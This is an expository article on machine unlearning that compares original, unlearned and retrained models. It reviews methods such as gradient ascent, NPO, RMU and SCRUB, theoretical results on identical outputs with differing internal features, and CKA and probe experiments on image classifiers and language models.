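# Comparing original, unlearned and retrained models to test whether unlearning changes internal features or only behaviour

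## What unlearning is and which models are compared

Machine unlearning alters a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on some part of its data. Researchers mostly judge the result by behaviour, checking whether the model still gives the answers it should have lost and whether it can still do everything else. A model can pass these checks and still contain the information in its internal activations. Some research therefore compares the internals of the unlearned model with those of the original model and of a model retrained from scratch without the data. This research dates mainly from 2025 and 2026, and much of it appears in preprints on image classifiers and small language models.

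Some reasons for removing data from a model are legal. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, for instance after they withdraw consent. In *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for large language models, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) cite this right as a motive for the field, along with copyright disputes such as the New York Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Developers may also want to remove mislabelled or outdated examples, samples planted by an attacker, or text that would help someone build a weapon. Deleting such data from the dataset does not change a model that has already trained on it.

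### Retraining and its substitutes

The obvious remedy is to discard the model and train another on the remaining data. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) calls this exact unlearning, because data that never entered training cannot have influenced the weights. However, it requires a whole training run for every deletion request. Developers can reduce the retraining by splitting the data into shards before training and training a separate model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of them. Those who did not split their data in advance turn to approximate unlearning, which modifies the trained model's weights using a fraction of the compute and aims to produce a model close to the one retraining would have produced.

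The developer divides the training data into a forget set, which is the data to be removed, and a retain set, which is the rest. The original model is trained on both. The unlearned model is the original model after an approximate unlearning method has been applied to it. The retrained model, sometimes called the oracle or the reference, is trained from scratch on the retain set alone, using the same procedure as the original. Researchers who work with small models can make all three. A company with a large deployed model usually cannot make the retrained one, which is why it wanted unlearning.

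Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the established formal definition, which borrows from differential privacy. Write A for the training procedure, D for the full dataset, S for the forget set and U for the unlearning method. The method satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible weight settings,

Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ,

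and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged. If ε and δ are both zero, unlearning and retraining produce identical distributions of models; larger values leave more room for a difference. Checking this for a deep network would mean estimating how close two distributions over a huge number of weights lie. In practice, as Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, observe, evaluators often settle for a weaker criterion, agreement between the outputs.

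If the goal is to match the retrained model, the unlearned model should still handle some forgotten examples correctly, because the retrained model does so by generalising from similar ones. Kurmanji and colleagues point out that conspicuously poor performance on an example can reveal that somebody had it unlearned, which harms privacy. They also note that the retrained model is the wrong target when a developer is removing biased labels, because the developer wants the model never to predict those labels, even if a retrained model would.

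### The methods that recur

Several unlearning methods for language models are based on gradient ascent, which raises the prediction loss on the forget set instead of lowering it as ordinary training does. This is meant to roughly undo the earlier training, but the updates do not weaken once the model has lost the answer. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows that the model can diverge at a rate linear in the number of steps, and that its text turns to gibberish. Gradient difference adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set to counteract this.

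Zhang and colleagues propose negative preference optimisation (NPO) as a fix. NPO treats each answer to be forgotten as a response to avoid, and compares its probability p with the probability p₀ that the original model gave it. The loss per example is (2/β)·log(1 + (p/p₀)^β), where β is a positive constant. Its derivative with respect to log p is 2(p/p₀)^β / (1 + (p/p₀)^β). This derivative is 1 at the start, when p equals p₀, the same as in gradient ascent, and it approaches zero as the answer becomes improbable. Users of NPO often add a retain-set term.

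*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which works on a model's activations instead of its answers. At one chosen layer, RMU pushes the activations for forget data towards a fixed random vector. A second term in the loss, written out in *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), keeps the activations for retain data close to those of the original model.

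Research on image classifiers uses a partly different set of methods. The mildest is fine-tuning on the retain set, which continues training without the forget set in the hope that its influence fades, but often it does not. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) tried this in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and the model still labelled 48% of the images from the forgotten class correctly. The random-labels method gives the forget examples arbitrary labels and trains the model on those. The SalUn method (*SalUn*, 2023) restricts such an update to the weights that matter most to the forget set.

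SCRUB, by Kurmanji and colleagues, trains a "student" that starts as a copy of the original model, the "teacher". Training alternates between steps that push the student's predictions away from the teacher's on the forget set and steps that pull them closer on the retain set, with the ordinary training loss added to the latter. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) involves no further training. It estimates how much each weight matters to the forget set and to the full training data, then shrinks the weights that matter disproportionately to the forget set.

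### Suppression and removal

The preprint *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) taught small language models the birth cities of invented people and then tried to make the models unlearn some of them. Suppose the original model completes a sentence about one person's birthplace with "Vienna", and the unlearned model does not. Two internal states could explain this. In suppression, the lower layers still produce activations from which "Vienna" could be decoded, but the upper layers keep the word from reaching the output. In removal, no layer encodes the link between the person and the city any longer. Someone who reads only the model's answers cannot tell the two apart, but someone who can fine-tune the model may be able to bring a suppressed answer back.

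Suppression is sometimes all that a developer needs. Ren and colleagues sort methods by intention, placing gradient ascent and NPO among those meant to remove knowledge, and RMU and training on incorrect labels among those meant to suppress it. They suggest that data-protection law may require removal, while a filter for harmful knowledge may only need suppression. However, a method meant to remove knowledge may not succeed. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained a small decoder on each layer of unlearned language models across three benchmarks, and concluded that current methods mostly leave the sensitive knowledge in the hidden layers.

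A network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. That list, taken as a vector, is the layer's representation of the input. A feature is a recurring pattern or direction in representations, such as a direction along which the activations shift whenever an image contains fur. Studies define features differently. Dolgova and colleagues define a feature as a pattern of strong and weak responses across a fixed set of images, and they obtain features by grouping similar patterns from several independently trained models. Other researchers extract features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary, or with a crosscoder. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) proposed crosscoders in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* as a way to give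 several models one shared dictionary.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from one layer's activations. To look for birth cities, a researcher trains the probe to predict them from the activations for some of the people, then tests it on the others. If it does well on the others, the layer encodes their cities in a form that can be read with a weighted sum of activations. Kaleem used twelve cities, so guessing would be right about 8% of the time.

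The logit lens needs no training. It skips the remaining layers and applies the model's own output layer to the activations at an intermediate layer, which gives a prediction at that depth. In a suppressed model, "Vienna" might rank high halfway through the network and drop sharply near the end.

In a relearning test, the researcher updates the unlearned model's weights by briefly fine-tuning it on half of the forgotten people, then asks it about the other half. The people are invented, and one person's birthplace gives no information about another's, so a model that never learned these facts should improve on the second half only about as much as it would after training on any similar list. A larger improvement suggests that the unlearned model still held the facts in some form and that fine-tuning made them accessible again.

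### Distance from the original, distance from retraining

These measurements mean little in isolation. Gao and colleagues trained linear probes on the last-layer representations of models that were supposed to have forgotten one CIFAR-10 class. After unlearning with random labels, the probe recognised 92% of the images from that class, although the model's own output got none of them right. The same probe still reached 77% on a model retrained without the class, so the 92% alone is not strong evidence that unlearning failed. The features that a network learns from nine classes are evidently enough to recognise most images of the tenth.

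On CIFAR-100, with one of the 100 classes removed, the probe was more accurate on the retrained model (85%) than on the original (75%), with the random-labels model in between (79%). These figures are rough because each class has only 100 test images. Still, probe accuracy on the random-labels model was about 15 points higher than on the retrained model for CIFAR-10 but no higher for CIFAR-100, so the two datasets lead to opposite verdicts on the same method.

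An unlearned model therefore has to be compared with both the original model, to measure how much unlearning changed the features, and retrained models, to check whether the features changed as retraining would have changed them. If only the distance from the original were measured, a method that scrambled the network at random could pass for thorough forgetting. The distance from the retrained model isn't enough either, because it can be the same for an unlearned model that has barely changed and one that has changed a lot but in a different way from retraining. Dolgova and colleagues measure both distances, which lets them distinguish three outcomes.

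| Distance from original | Distance from retrained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Large | The original features persist |
| Large | Large | The features change without approaching those of retraining |
| Large | Small | The unlearned model recovers the retrained features |

The comparison assumes that retraining changes the model's features. If the original and retrained models hardly differ, the unlearned model can be close to both, leaving little to detect. Matching the retrained model can also require adding features as well as removing them, because retraining can drop some of the original's features and develop others that the original lacked.

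Retraining also doesn't produce one fixed model. Training usually involves randomness in the starting weights or the order of the examples, both controlled by a number called the random seed. Two runs on the same retain set with different seeds end in different weights, and features that appear in one run need not appear in the other. The distance from an unlearned model to a single retrained model therefore reflects both the effect of unlearning and the randomness of that run. To account for this, researchers can retrain several models, measure how much they differ from one another, and count a gap between the unlearned and retrained models as evidence only if it is larger than that variation. Dolgova and colleagues compare sets of 20 seeds, and Kaleem retrained language models with three.

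Some critics reject retrained models as a standard for judging unlearning, and Kurmanji and colleagues relay two of their arguments. Thudi and co-authors showed that training on two datasets with no overlap can give arbitrarily similar weights, so closeness to a retrained model's weights does not prove that the data has gone. This matters more for claims about a model's history than for claims about what it encodes, since two models with the same weights encode the same things. Goel and co-authors argued that retraining with different settings, such as another learning rate, leads to a different distribution of models, so a method may forget properly and still not match the retrained models used for comparison. Experimenters can hold the training procedure fixed, but the comparison then shows only whether unlearning matches retraining under that procedure.

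### Untraining and unlearning

What the developer wants to remove determines which data to leave out when training the retrained model. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the word "unlearning" has been used for two different problems. Untraining removes the influence of the examples in the forget set. Unlearning, in their stricter sense, removes the whole concept or behaviour that those examples represent, including instances outside the forget set.

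They illustrate the difference with a dataset of shapes. The forget set holds two circles and a star, and the remaining data has several more circles but fewer stars. A model retrained without those three examples still recognises circles, because it learned them from the others, but fails on the forgotten star, which is the correct result for untraining. If the aim is to unlearn the concepts of circle and star, the reference is a model trained without any circles or stars, which fails on all of them. If the original model had not memorised the forget examples and would have handled them equally well without training on them, untraining should leave the model unchanged, while unlearning the concepts would still require a large change.

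The reference for untraining is A(D∖S). For unlearning it is A(D∖S_full), where S_full contains every training example of the concept. Choosing the wrong reference can reverse the conclusion. A model whose circle features have vanished would count as off target against the first reference and as a success against the second. Triantafillou and colleagues note that untraining and unlearning are the same problem when the forget set already contains every example of the concept. This applies to Gao and colleagues, who remove whole image classes, and to Kaleem, who leaves out every record about the forgotten people.

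A reference is much harder to build for hazardous knowledge in a large language model. Developers cannot list every pretraining passage that contributed to the knowledge, and outside researchers may not know what the training data was, so the forget set they use might not be part of it. Some capabilities, such as detecting edges in images, arise from so many different examples that no natural S_full exists, and Triantafillou and colleagues exclude these capabilities from their definition.

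## What theory says about equal outputs and unequal features

Several proofs from 2025 and 2026 concern what evaluators can miss when they compare only outputs. They are about simplified models, and each depends on assumptions that a real network may not meet.

### Identical outputs, different representations

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, prove that an unlearned model can give the same output as a retrained model on every training example, forgotten or retained, and still represent some of those examples differently. They divide a classifier into a feature extractor, which turns an input x into a representation h(x), and a linear prediction head W, which turns that representation into class scores Wh(x). An image classifier often has hundreds of activations in its last hidden layer but only ten or a hundred classes, so the representation can change in some directions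 without changing the scores. These directions are the nonzero vectors z for which Wz = 0. Together with zero, they make up the kernel of W.

The construction starts from a retrained model and adds one such vector z to the representation of every forget example, leaving the retained examples unchanged. The scores for a forget example stay the same because W(h(x) + z) = Wh(x) + Wz = Wh(x). Suppose a layer has two activations and the head reads only the first. If the retrained model represents a forgotten image as (3, 0) and the unlearned model represents it as (3, 5), both models output 3. Yong and colleagues add that another linear readout can expose the shift. If w·z is not zero, a readout with weights w shifts by w·z on every forget example. In this example, a readout of the second activation shifts by 5.

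The theorem applies only if the head has a nonzero kernel, which it always does when the layer has more activations than the head has outputs. At the last layer of a language model, the vocabulary is usually much larger than the number of activations, so this construction may not be available there. The proof also constructs the representations directly, without showing that any unlearning method would produce them or how large the hidden difference tends to be. Yong and colleagues call the theorem modest and use it only to justify measuring representations as well as outputs, which they then do in image classifiers.

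Many similarity scores first subtract the average representation of the examples being compared. The construction moves every forget example by the same vector, so subtracting the average over the forget set alone removes the shift, and the score would be a perfect match. To detect the shift, a researcher has to include retained examples in the comparison or skip the subtraction.

### One update to the prediction head

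A difference in features that does not alter the head's output has no effect on behaviour while the head is fixed. But developers change the head when they fine-tune a model or adapt it to another task, and attackers change it when they try to recover forgotten knowledge. Dolgova and colleagues describe what happens when the head changes in Proposition 3.1.

Retrained and unlearned models that give identical outputs on N inputs can still respond differently to further training. Each model computes f(x) = Wᵀφ(x), where φ(x) is its representation of x and W is its head. Suppose the representations are frozen and only the head is trained, for one gradient step of size η on one of these inputs, xᵢ, and its label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the output, gᵢ, is the same for both models because their outputs are equal. The step changes the head by −η φ(xᵢ)gᵢᵀ, which changes the output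 at another input xⱼ by −η gᵢ (φ(xᵢ)·φ(xⱼ)). This change depends on the dot product of the two inputs' representations, which can differ between the models.

A model's Gram matrix K collects these overlaps. Its entry in row i and column j is φ(xᵢ)·φ(xⱼ). Carry out the one-step update on each of the N inputs separately, starting again from the original head each time. Let Dᵢ be the squared difference between the two models' outputs after the update on xᵢ, added up over all N inputs. The proposition states that

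Σᵢ Dᵢ / (η²‖gᵢ‖²) = ‖K_retrained − K_unlearned‖²,

where the right-hand side is the sum of the squared entries of the difference. Once the step size and the gradients have been divided out, the total disagreement is exactly the squared distance between the Gram matrices.

Two inputs are enough to show this. Suppose the retrained model represents them as 1 and 1 and has a head weight of 1. The unlearned model represents them as (1, 0) and (0, 1) and has the head (1, 1). With the loss ½(f − y)² and target y = 0, the gradient with respect to the output f is 1. The step size is 0.1.

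| | Retrained model | Unlearned model |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs before the step | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Head after a step on the first input | 0.9 | (0.9, 1) |
| Outputs after the step | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 and 1 |

In the retrained model, both inputs use the same activation, so a training step on the first input changes both outputs equally. In the unlearned model, they use different activations, so the same step leaves the second output unchanged. The retrained model's Gram matrix has 1 in all four entries, while the unlearned model's has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The matrices differ by 1 in two entries, so the squared difference is 2. The left-hand side is also 2, because the step on the first input leaves a gap of 0.1 between the models' outputs at the second, which contributes 0.1²/0.1² = 1, and the step on the second input contributes another 1.

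If these were two forgotten examples, relearning one would affect the other in the retrained model but not in the unlearned one. Conversely, an unlearned model may keep overlaps among forgotten examples that the retrained model lacks, and then a little relearning would bring back more than it should.

Dolgova and colleagues connect the result to features by first subtracting the average representation. The centred Gram matrix is then a sum of terms λuuᵀ, one for each feature, where u is the feature's pattern of responses across the inputs and λ is its strength. Models whose features differ in pattern or strength therefore generally have different centred matrices. The difference between the centred matrices is never larger than the difference between the full ones, so it gives a lower bound on the disagreement. In the example above, the bound is 1 and the true value is 2. A small centred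 difference does not guarantee a small disagreement. In the construction by Yong and colleagues, the centred matrices on the forget set are identical, but the full matrices generally differ.

The proposition assumes exact agreement at the start, a linear head, frozen representations and one plain gradient step. It also divides by the size of the gradients, so the effect is harder to see when they are small. When both models already fit an example almost perfectly, the gradient is close to zero and the head barely moves, whatever the representations are. Forgotten examples that both models get wrong have large gradients, so the result is most relevant to relearning. The equality is for the total over N separate updates, so any one update may show little of the mismatch.

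Dolgova and colleagues also consider the objection that an unlearned model's representation and head need not jointly reproduce one retrained model, as long as the information has gone. They call the difference between the unlearned and retrained models' representations harmless if the unlearned model's head would give the same outputs from either. After one step on some input, the difference remains harmless only if it is at right angles to the unlearned model's representation of that input. The hidden vector z from the earlier construction would usually fail this test after a step on a forget example, because the representation of that example contains z.

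The difference has to be zero to stay harmless under steps on d + 1 different inputs whose representations span a d-dimensional layer. Dolgova and colleagues prove that such inputs exist for feed-forward networks whose layers never get wider and whose weight matrices have full rank, with activation functions such as tanh, sigmoid or leaky ReLU. The proof does not cover transformers or ordinary ReLU, which is flat for negative inputs.

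### Deletion can require a new feature

These results show when a mismatch in features would matter, but not which features retraining would produce. Dolgova and colleagues built a small model that shows how a retrained model can come to rely on a feature the original lacked.

ε is the fraction of the data to be forgotten, and it lies between 0 and ½. Each example has three input numbers and a label y that is either 1 or −1. The data come from a pair (z₁, z₂) drawn uniformly from the four combinations of 1 and −1. The product z₁z₂ is 1 when the two numbers match and −1 when they differ. This is the XOR rule, which no linear function of z₁ and z₂ can compute.

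| Group | Share of data | Label y | First input | Other two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | 1 − ε | z₁z₂ | cy | √ε·(z₁, z₂) |
| Forgotten | ε | −z₁z₂ | cy | √(1−ε)·(z₁, z₂) |

The first input is a shortcut that reveals the label in both groups, and the constant c sets its strength. The XOR rule gives the right label for retained examples and the wrong one for forgotten examples, so the two groups have opposite effects on the XOR part of the network. The size of each effect is the group's share of the data times the square of its scale. Forgotten examples are rarer, but their last two inputs are larger, so the effects are (1 − ε)·ε for the retained group and −ε·(1 − ε) for the forgotten group, which sum to zero.

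The network is

f = a·s + ½(u·z̃)² − ½(v·z̃)²,

where s is the shortcut input and z̃ is the scaled pair. The weight a controls the shortcut. The two squared terms can express the XOR rule because z₁z₂ = ¼(z₁ + z₂)² − ¼(z₁ − z₂)². Training minimises the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−yf)) by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, over the whole distribution at once. It starts from a = 0 and u = v = (δ, 0), where δ is a positive number.

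At the start u equals v, so the squared terms cancel and the network's output does not depend on z̃. On the full data, the gradients on u and v stay exactly zero, so only a grows. The original model labels everything correctly through the shortcut, and the strength of its XOR feature, measured as the variance of the representation in that direction, is exactly zero.

Deleting the forgotten group removes the cancellation. The two vectors then separate, with u = δ(cosh G, sinh G) and v = δ(cosh G, −sinh G), while a = cG/ε, where G starts at zero and grows without limit during training. The shortcut's strength is a²c², which grows only as the square of G. The XOR feature's strength is 2ε(1 − ε)δ⁴ sinh²(2G), which grows exponentially because the gradients on u and v increase with u and v. The ratio of the shortcut's strength to the XOR feature's therefore tends to zero for any ε in the range.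 To match retraining, an unlearning method has to build the XOR feature, which had zero strength in the original model.

This result describes the limit of endless training, which can take a very long time to approach. With ε = 0.05 and c = δ = 1, the formulas in the proof imply that the XOR feature overtakes the shortcut after roughly 6 × 10²⁹ units of training time, where one unit equals 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. It takes this long because the shortcut soon fits the data so well that hardly any gradient is left. With a weak shortcut, c = 0.1, the XOR feature is stronger than the shortcut from the start of retraining. Whether a real training run would reach the new feature therefore depends heavily on the shortcut's strength.

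### Where random labels and gradient ascent end up

Dolgova and colleagues then apply unlearning methods to the original model from this construction. With only two labels, the random-labels method effectively labels each forgotten example by a coin flip, so an output of zero minimises the average loss. On a forgotten example, the shortcut and the XOR rule contribute terms of opposite sign to the output, with sizes ac and 2(1 − ε)u₁u₂ respectively. Training lowers a and increases the XOR term until the two terms cancel and the gradient vanishes.

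So the method does learn the new feature, but only as much of it as the cancellation requires. The strength of the XOR feature can also be written as 8ε(1 − ε)u₁²u₂². Setting ac = 2(1 − ε)u₁u₂ then gives the limit

shortcut strength / XOR strength = (1 − ε)/(2ε).

The ratio is 9.5 at ε = 0.05 and 49.5 at ε = 0.01, whereas under retraining it tends to zero. The shortcut therefore dominates more as the deletion gets smaller. On retained examples, the XOR rule supplies only a fraction ε of the output in this limit, so at ε = 0.05 the shortcut still supplies 95% of it.

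Adding ordinary training on the retain set does not change the limiting ratio of the two feature strengths. Both features now grow indefinitely, but the random labels keep the outputs on forgotten examples near zero, which holds the strengths in the same proportion. This is true for any positive weight on the random-label loss.

The outputs on forgotten examples also differ from the retrained model's. The retrained model eventually labels these examples wrongly and with confidence, because the XOR rule is reversed for them. The predictions of the model trained only on random labels approach an even split between the labels, but at any finite time they still slightly favour the correct one. An evaluator who checked the forgotten examples would notice the difference, so this is not a case of fully equal outputs hiding unequal features. It does show that a plausible unlearning objective can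 lead to a different mixture of features than retraining does.

Gradient ascent does not stop at an output of zero. It keeps lowering a and strengthening the XOR feature, so at some point the ratio between them matches the retrained model's, but this can take a long time. For an example with margin m = yf, the logistic loss has a gradient of size 1/(1 + e^m). An original model trained until a reaches A has a margin of Ac on the forgotten examples, so ascent starts with a gradient of about e^(−Ac). Training the original model to a = A took time A/c + (e^(cA) − 1)/c². Both training and ascent spend most of their time where the gradient is tiny, so their durations grow at the same exponential rate as A increases.

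As the original training time increases, the time that ascent needs, divided by the retraining time, tends to

R = ∫₀^∞ exp(−x − (1 − ε)δ² sinh(2(1 − ε)x/c²)) dx.

R always lies between 0 and 1, and approaches 1 as the shortcut gets stronger or the starting value δ gets smaller. At ε = 0.05 and δ = 1, it is about 0.31 for c = 1 and about 0.83 for c = 3. Ascent therefore takes nearly as long as retraining only in the worst case. The theorem is also about optimisation time, not computation. If each step processes a whole dataset, a step on the forgotten 5% takes about a nineteenth of the computation of a step on the remaining 95%, so ascent could still need much less computation than retraining.

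The construction relies on exact cancellation in the full data. If the scaling were slightly off, the original model would learn some XOR feature, or a reversed version of it, and the contrast with retraining would be less clear. Dolgova and colleagues chose the quadratic network so that they could solve the equations, and their proof doesn't show how often groups in real datasets offset each other like this. One example is enough to refute the idea that unlearning only has to remove features, but researchers have to measure trained networks to find out how common the problem is. In image classifiers, Dolgova and colleagues find that retraining both loses and gains features.

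### Training order and retrain equivalence

In the toy model, all the data arrive together, but developers train language models in stages, for example on general text, then instructions, then refusals of unsafe requests. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that the order of these stages can determine what unlearning achieves.

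Yu and colleagues define retrain equivalence by outputs, requiring that the average squared distance between the unlearned and retrained models' predictions on a test set not exceed a chosen tolerance. Their claim concerns local unlearning methods, which need only the gradients computed on the forget set. These include gradient ascent, NPO without a retain-set term, and SimNPO, a variant of NPO that drops the comparison with the original model. They exclude methods that use retained data, methods that alter the original training to make later deletion easier, and certified procedures that make stronger assumptions about access to the model or data.

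The theorem itself is narrower, since it covers only gradient ascent in linear regression with more parameters than the data can determine. One model trains on dataset A and then on dataset B, and a second model trains on B and then A. Each stage uses ridge regression with a penalty on moving away from the previous stage's weights, so the order leaves a trace in the result. Both models then undergo gradient ascent on the squared loss over the same k forget examples, whose inputs form the matrix X. Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels the labels, which leaves a simple rule for the difference Δ between their weights after t steps:

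Δₜ = (I + (2η/k)XᵀX)ᵗ Δ₀.

The part of Δ₀ that lies in the directions spanned by the forget inputs grows exponentially, and the rest stays constant. If the data come from continuous distributions, the growing part is nonzero with probability one. The two models' predictions on a large enough test set therefore diverge exponentially. After enough steps, the predictions differ too much for both models to be within the tolerance of the same retrained model.

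Gradient ascent could still pass close to the retrained model early on. The result is also less damaging than it sounds, because ascent on a squared loss diverges even from a single starting point. Errors on the forget set also grow exponentially, so after enough steps neither model resembles any retrained model, whatever its history. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that long runs tend to ruin a model and that practitioners avoid them, so they also test short runs on language models.

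The mechanism also differs from the one in Proposition 3.1. In linear regression the inputs serve as the features, so both models have the same representations and the same Gram matrix. If the two models agreed exactly on the forget inputs before unlearning, the difference between them would never grow. The theorem describes how ascent amplifies an existing gap between the models' outputs, and it does not involve hidden features.

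Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen base models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on four datasets in sequence. Three covered general instructions, facts about invented authors and worked solutions to school maths problems, always in that order. The fourth taught the model to refuse unsafe questions, and it came first, second, third or last. The researchers then unlearned the refusals with gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO. Without the refusal stage, the training sequence is the same in all four cases, so they share a single retrained target, apart from random variation between runs.

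The four versions of each model behaved differently within a few steps. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model under gradient ascent, the average log-probability of the refusals and 20 rephrasings of them fell by 14.9 when the refusal stage had come first, but by only 2.9 when it had come last. In 13 of the 15 pairings of model and method in the published scores, unlearning was slowest straight after the model had learned the refusals, although the text reports only one exception. For the larger models, the effect of unlearning on maths accuracy varied by over 20% between orderings. In two of the Llama models, even versions that had started with almost identical predictions on the relevant prompts diverged. Internal differences could explain this, but the study did not look inside the models.

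In a further experiment on how deep the forgetting went, Yu and colleagues taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model a refusal and two differently worded compliant answers to each of 40 unsafe prompts, using all six possible orders. They then applied gradient ascent to one of the compliant answers. In four of the orders, only that answer became unlikely. In the two orders where the model had learned that answer first, the other compliant answer became unlikely too.

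These experiments measure how far the unlearned models are from one another, not how far each is from a retrained model. If the unlearned models share one target, a large divergence means that at most one of them can be close to it. There is little evidence on random variation, because repeated runs took too much computing for all but the smallest models. In one of these, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the spread across four seeds was narrow at first and widened as unlearning went on.

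Yu and colleagues conclude that when a model has trained in stages, an unlearning method can have at most two of three properties: ignoring the training history, using only forget-set gradients, and achieving retrain equivalence. They prove a version of this for gradient ascent in linear models, but the support for NPO, SimNPO and neural networks in general is experimental.

No direct rebuttal seems to have been published. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) gives a related negative result for a wider class of methods, namely any unlearning procedure that receives only the trained model and the examples to delete, whether or not it uses gradients. The method must satisfy a bound on the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which implies the (ε, δ) definition of unlearning for suitable constants. It must also leave the model nearly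 unchanged when there is nothing to delete, which rules out trivial solutions such as always returning a blank model.

Under these conditions, if a suitably hard dataset exists, no such method can satisfy one fixed bound for all datasets and deletion requests. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* shows that one exists whenever the class of possible models has a finite teaching dimension, meaning that a limited number of examples can identify any model in the class. This is a worst-case result, so a method could still do well on a particular dataset. The obstacle is missing information about the retained data rather than the order of training. The paper therefore also examines how much a model would have to memorise about its training set to make later deletions possible without that data.

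## Comparing whole layers with the original and retrained models

The theorem by Yong and colleagues shows that an unlearned model can match a retrained one in its outputs but differ from it internally. It doesn't show whether existing unlearning methods leave such a difference. Several groups have looked for one by comparing whole layers, which they can do without first deciding what a layer's features are. Almost all of their evidence comes from unlearning entire classes in image classifiers.

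### Centred kernel alignment

Researchers cannot simply subtract one network's activations from another's, because the tenth unit in one network may play the same role as the fiftieth unit in the other. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and co-authors applied to neural networks in 2019, instead compares how two layers arrange the same inputs relative to one another.

Feed n inputs through both networks and write the activations as two matrices, X and Y, with one row per input and one column per unit. Subtract from each column its average, which is the centring step. The matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ are then the centred Gram matrices from the previous section, and hold the dot product for every pair of inputs. Linear CKA is

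CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖),

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. This is the cosine between the two matrices when each is read as one long list of numbers. It equals 1 if the two layers arrange the inputs identically apart from scale, and 0 if the arrangements have nothing in common.

Rotating a layer's activations or multiplying them all by a constant leaves the score unchanged, but stretching them more in some directions than others changes it. This happens even though a linear probe could still recover the same information.

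Suppose a model with two activations is shown four photographs, of a cat and a dog, each indoors and outdoors. The first activation is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the second is 1 for indoors and −1 for outdoors. The model's CKA with a model that has only one of these activations is 0.71, whichever one it is, so the score doesn't show which information is missing. If the second activation were a tenth as large, the model's CKA with one that has only the first activation would rise above 0.9999, although a linear probe could still separate indoors from outdoors perfectly. Directions with large variance dominate CKA, so a low-variance trace of a forgotten class may hardly affect the score even when a probe can detect it.

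On the forget set alone, CKA also misses the shared shift described in the previous section. (The formula that Yong and colleagues print omits the centring step, although the name of the measure implies it.)

### ImageNet with 100 classes removed

Studies of class unlearning usually remove one class from a small dataset. In *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025; journal version 2026), Kim, Cha and Kim used ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on the whole dataset and retrained another without 100 randomly chosen classes. They then applied eight unlearning methods to the original model and, as a separate comparison, fine-tuned it on the retain set. They computed CKA on the features that feed the classifier, using images from ImageNet and three other collections.

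Two methods produced outputs close to the retrained model's. Pseudo-labelling relabels each forgotten image with the remaining class to which the original model assigns the highest probability, then trains the model on these labels. The resulting model labelled 1.0% of the forgotten training images and 79.5% of the retained ones correctly, against 0% and 76.0% for the retrained model. DUCK, which moves the representation of each forgotten image towards the average of the nearest wrong class, reached 0.9% and 74.6%. After each of the nine procedures, however, the model's representations were more similar to the original's than to the retrained model's.

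Gradient ascent, random labels and SalUn produced models that resembled neither the original nor the retrained model. Their CKA with the retrained model was 0.10 or lower on the three other collections, and they were so damaged that they classified at most about a fifth of the retained images correctly.

The result for the two better methods is harder to interpret. An unlearned model starts as a copy of the original, so some extra resemblance to it is expected. Kim and colleagues also report no CKA between separately retrained models. Their retrained model scores 1 because they compare it with itself, and a second retrained model would score less. Pseudo-labelling scored between 0.845 and 0.916 on the three collections, but we don't know whether a second retrained model would score higher. The original scored between 0.818 and 0.898 without any unlearning, so removing 100 random classes had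 not changed the features much. Most ImageNet classes closely resemble many others, and training on those others can produce similar features even after a class is removed.

To create a larger change, Kim and colleagues chose the classes to remove by their similarity to another dataset. In one version, they used CUB, which contains photographs of 200 bird species, and removed the 100 or 300 ImageNet classes whose average features were closest to it. They then tested how well each model's features distinguish bird species by giving each test photograph the most common label among its five nearest neighbours.

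| Model | CKA with retrained, 100 classes removed | Species accuracy, 100 removed | CKA with retrained, 300 removed | Species accuracy, 300 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.697 | 43.4% | 0.596 | 43.4% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 0.750 | 37.3% | 0.668 | 35.8% |
| DUCK | 0.782 | 33.6% | 0.722 | 32.7% |
| Retrained | 1 (itself) | 23.9% | 1 (itself) | 14.0% |

Retraining without the 300 most bird-like classes cut species accuracy by about two thirds, while pseudo-labelling cut it by less than a fifth. Yet the pseudo-labelling model classified only 1% of the images from the removed classes correctly. This evidence is more persuasive than the CKA scores because a difference of 20 percentage points in accuracy based on the features is unlikely to come from the random seed. The choice of settings also favoured the unlearning methods. Kim and colleagues chose the number of training epochs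 for the random removals partly using a combined score that rises with similarity to the retrained model, and they reused those settings here.

The researchers suspect that unlearning mostly alters the final layer, since that is the easiest way to change the predictions. To support this, they repeated the unlearning with only the final layer trainable. For several methods, the output scores differed only slightly from those of full unlearning, and the features were highly similar.

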